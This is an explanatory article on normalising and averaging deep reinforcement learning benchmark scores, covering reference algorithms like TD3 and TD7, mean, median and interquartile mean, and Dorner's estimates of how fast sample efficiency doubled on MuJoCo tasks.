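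*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) uses the same TD3 numbers but labels the column "Optimal Score". The label is misleading, because SimbaV2 scores about twice as high as TD3 on Humanoid. A normalised score of 1 on these tasks means that an algorithm matched TD3's result in one set of experiments, and it shouldn't be read as an upper limit.

### What motionless bodies earn

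TD3's Humanoid score of 5,165 is barely above the 5,000 points that a humanoid can earn by standing still. Ignoring control costs, standing still gets a normalised score of (5,000 − 120) / (5,165 − 120) = 0.97. A paper could therefore report that its algorithm nearly matches TD3 on Humanoid even if the humanoid never takes a step. With TD7 as the reference, standing still gets 0.48.

An algorithm can also get a normalised mean above zero without moving. If it learned to keep all five bodies upright and motionless, it would earn 5,000 points on Humanoid, 1,000 each on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, and 0 on Half-Cheetah, again ignoring control costs. Its normalised mean would be 0.36 with the TD3 references and 0.20 with the TD7 references.

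Random play is a poor zero point here because a random policy falls over almost at once. Its 120 points on Humanoid correspond to about 24 steps. On Half-Cheetah it scores below zero. The penalty for random torques is about 200 points an episode, and the other 89 points lost imply that the body drifts slowly backwards. Subtracting the score of a motionless body would separate moving from just surviving, but would make many early training results negative.

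### References as weights

A normalised mean is still a weighted sum of raw points. Each task's weight is 1 divided by the difference between its two reference scores, so a point on that task counts for less when the reference algorithm did well on it. One Hopper point counts as much as 3.4 Half-Cheetah points with the TD3 references and 4.5 with the TD7 references.

Changing the weights can change the ranking. If the TD3 references are applied to the three tasks they share with the table from Henderson and colleagues, PPO averages 0.63, TRPO 0.61, ACKTR 0.58 and DDPG 0.46. Dividing by the best score on the same three tasks put ACKTR ahead of TRPO. They swap because TD3's Half-Cheetah score is twice DDPG's, so TRPO's poor result there costs it only half as much. (The 2017 runs used v1 of the tasks and an older engine, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and shouldn't be read as a comparison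 with TD3.)

The random score also affects the normalised score. For the reaching task in HumanoidBench, Lee and colleagues list a random score of 260 and Nauman and colleagues list −5,024, though both papers use 12,000 as the upper reference. A robot that earns 4,000 points therefore gets a normalised score of 0.32 with the first random score and 0.53 with the second. The random scores probably differ because Lee and colleagues removed the robot's hands, while Nauman and colleagues' list also covers tasks that need them.

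Offline learning, where an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try its own actions, uses yet another set of reference scores. The usual MuJoCo recordings come from a collection called D4RL, and papers normalise their scores so that an expert gets 100. An offline score of 98 on Hopper and an online score of 1.26 are therefore on different scales, even after dividing the offline score by 100.

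Lee and colleagues tested an offline version of SimbaV2 on nine D4RL datasets, which cover three bodies at three levels of data quality. It averaged 86.7, against 87.2 for an offline version of TD7. TD7 scored higher on seven of the nine datasets, but the averages were close mostly because SimbaV2 led by 22 points on one Hopper dataset.

### Mean, median and interquartile mean

Even after normalisation, one or two tasks with very high scores can dominate the mean. Lee and colleagues tested SimbaV2 on 57 tasks. The five Gym tasks are 9 percent of these but contribute 16 percent of the total normalised score, because their scores are normalised against TD3, which is a weak reference for them, while scores on most of the other benchmarks have a maximum near 1.

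The median is the middle score when the tasks are ranked by score, so an outlier can't distort it, but it doesn't reflect how well the algorithm did on most of the tasks. SimbaV2's median over the five Gym tasks is its Walker2d score, 1.76, and would still be 1.76 if the algorithm had learned nothing on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Florian Dorner used the median for Atari because a few games often dominate the mean, but he pointed out that it doesn't show progress on the hardest games.

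In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean as a compromise. It pools the runs from all tasks and seeds, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Many papers now use their software library, RLiable, which calculates the interquartile mean along with bootstrap intervals.

The interquartile mean is less sensitive to a few failed runs than the mean, and it uses more of the data than the median. With only five tasks, though, it can leave whole tasks out. Lee and colleagues ran five seeds on each Gym task, which makes 25 runs, so the interquartile mean discards the six lowest and the six highest. If the seeds on each task scored about the same, the six lowest are the five Half-Cheetah runs and one Hopper run, and the six highest are the five Humanoid runs and one Ant run. Giving each of the other 13 runs its task's mean score produces an average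 of 1.639, close to the published 1.637. The interquartile mean is then in effect an average of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and a further gain on Humanoid would not change it.

The three statistics can also disagree about which setting is best. The table shows Lee and colleagues' published scores for SimbaV2 on the Gym tasks with different numbers of network updates per simulated step, with 95 percent intervals for the mean.

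| Updates per step | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.418 (1.264 to 1.569) | 1.468 | 1.433 |
| 2 | 1.617 (1.513 to 1.719) | 1.616 | 1.637 |
| 4 | 1.620 (1.470 to 1.773) | 1.615 | 1.617 |
| 8 | 1.598 (1.419 to 1.780) | 1.602 | 1.581 |

The mean is highest with four updates, and the other two measures are highest with two. The differences among the last three rows are far smaller than the intervals, so it seems that more than two updates didn't help.

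In this table, the median of the five task scores for two updates is 1.76, but the published median is 1.616, almost the same as the mean. The same thing happens on the easier Control Suite tasks, where the median of the 21 task scores is 0.944, but the published median is 0.875 and the mean is 0.874. The program most likely averaged over the tasks for each seed and then took the median over the seeds. That is a legitimate statistic, but it measures how a typical seed did across all tasks, not how the algorithm did on a typical task. Swapping the rows and columns of the results before passing them to a library would produce this result.

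### What recent papers report

Dorner wrote in 2021 that papers on the Gym tasks rarely normalised their scores. Most of the Control Suite papers he looked at didn't plot an overall average or median either, even though the suite's common scale was meant to allow it. That has changed, and Lee and colleagues, for example, report the raw score for every task and the normalised mean, median and interquartile mean across tasks, all with intervals. Readers can use the raw scores to redo the normalisation with other references, as in the table above.

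Nauman and colleagues tested a method that trains on the same experience under many different weightings of the reward terms but always evaluates with the original reward. Adding it to SimbaV2 raised the final normalised score by about 10 percent over 23 tasks with ten seeds each. They weight every task and seed equally, so HumanoidBench, with 14 tasks, accounts for 61 percent of the runs and the Gym tasks for 22 percent. The overall figure can't show whether the gain is spread across the benchmarks or comes from one of them, but readers can check this in the appendix, which plots learning curves for each task.

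The bootstrap intervals in these papers describe the uncertainty from the choice of seeds but not from the choice of tasks. A tight interval for an average over five running tasks doesn't show what the average would be on five others, and the Swimmer example suggests that a single task can change the ranking.

### Counting steps instead of points

Dorner's method avoids averaging points by counting the steps, S, that an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score. He defines the algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/S.

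This measure doesn't depend on the reward scale and needs no reference algorithm. If Gym had given ten points per metre per second instead of one, and scaled up the control cost to match, the target on Half-Cheetah would be 20,000 instead of 2,000, and the same policies would reach it after the same number of steps.

To measure progress over time, Dorner collected training curves from published papers. At the date of each paper, he recorded the smallest number of steps anyone had needed so far, then fitted an exponential curve to those records. Papers that didn't improve on the record still count in the fit, so periods without progress lengthen the estimated doubling time. The table gives the doubling time of the best efficiency, which is also the time in which the number of steps needed halved.

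| Task | Lower target | Doubling time | Higher target | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 2,000 | 8.8 months | 6,000 | 7.3 months |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 14.6 months | 3,000 | 10.9 months |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 24.0 months | 3,000 | 8.0 months |
| Ant | 1,000 | 16.4 months | 3,000 | 11.6 months |
| Humanoid | 2,000 | 6.5 months | 6,000 | 4.8 months |

On Half-Cheetah, the number of steps the best algorithm needed halved every nine months, so after three years it was about a sixteenth of the original number. The ten doubling times in the table average 11 months.

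Progress was faster on the higher target in every task, and those figures may matter more because most of the lower targets partly measure how quickly an algorithm learns not to fall. Under the reward formulas, a hopper, walker or ant can earn about 1,000 points by standing still for a full episode, and a humanoid earns 2,000 by staying up for 400 steps. Half-Cheetah's lower target is the only one that a policy can't reach without moving forward.

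The estimates are rough. When Dorner changed the fitting method, the estimate for Half-Cheetah at 2,000 points stayed between 8.1 and 8.8 months, but the estimate for Humanoid at 2,000 ranged from 4.2 to 11.1. He also had to read the numbers off published plots. A noisy curve can first cross the target by chance, and some plots were too coarse near the start to use. For Half-Cheetah at 2,000 and Ant at 1,000, he left out results that might have set a new record.

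Some of the early results come from later papers that introduced competing algorithms, such as the TD3 paper, which supplied the curves for TRPO, DDPG and ACKTR. Researchers had less reason to tune the older algorithms than their own, which could make the early results look worse and progress look faster. Dorner raises a related concern, that early researchers tuned their algorithms for the final score and later ones increasingly tuned for speed. On Atari, retuning an existing algorithm, Rainbow, for short training runs improved its efficiency more than tenfold without any new idea.

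Dorner's data also mix task versions. He used only v1 results for papers up to the end of 2018, but for 2019 and 2020 he included v2 results and results from papers that didn't state a version. A drop in the number of steps after the switch could therefore come partly from the change in task. This matters most for Ant and Humanoid, because some of the later papers may have used MuJoCo 2.0, where the contact forces read zero. The nine-month figure for Half-Cheetah is among the safer ones because that task has no contact forces in its observation or reward, though the engine changed there too.

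The trend can't continue for long. Dorner calculated that if it continued on the Control Suite's walking task, within six and a half years an algorithm would reach 400 points after a single simulated step of training. His data end in August 2020 and count only the steps of the final training run, so every figure in the table leaves out the steps researchers used for tuning.
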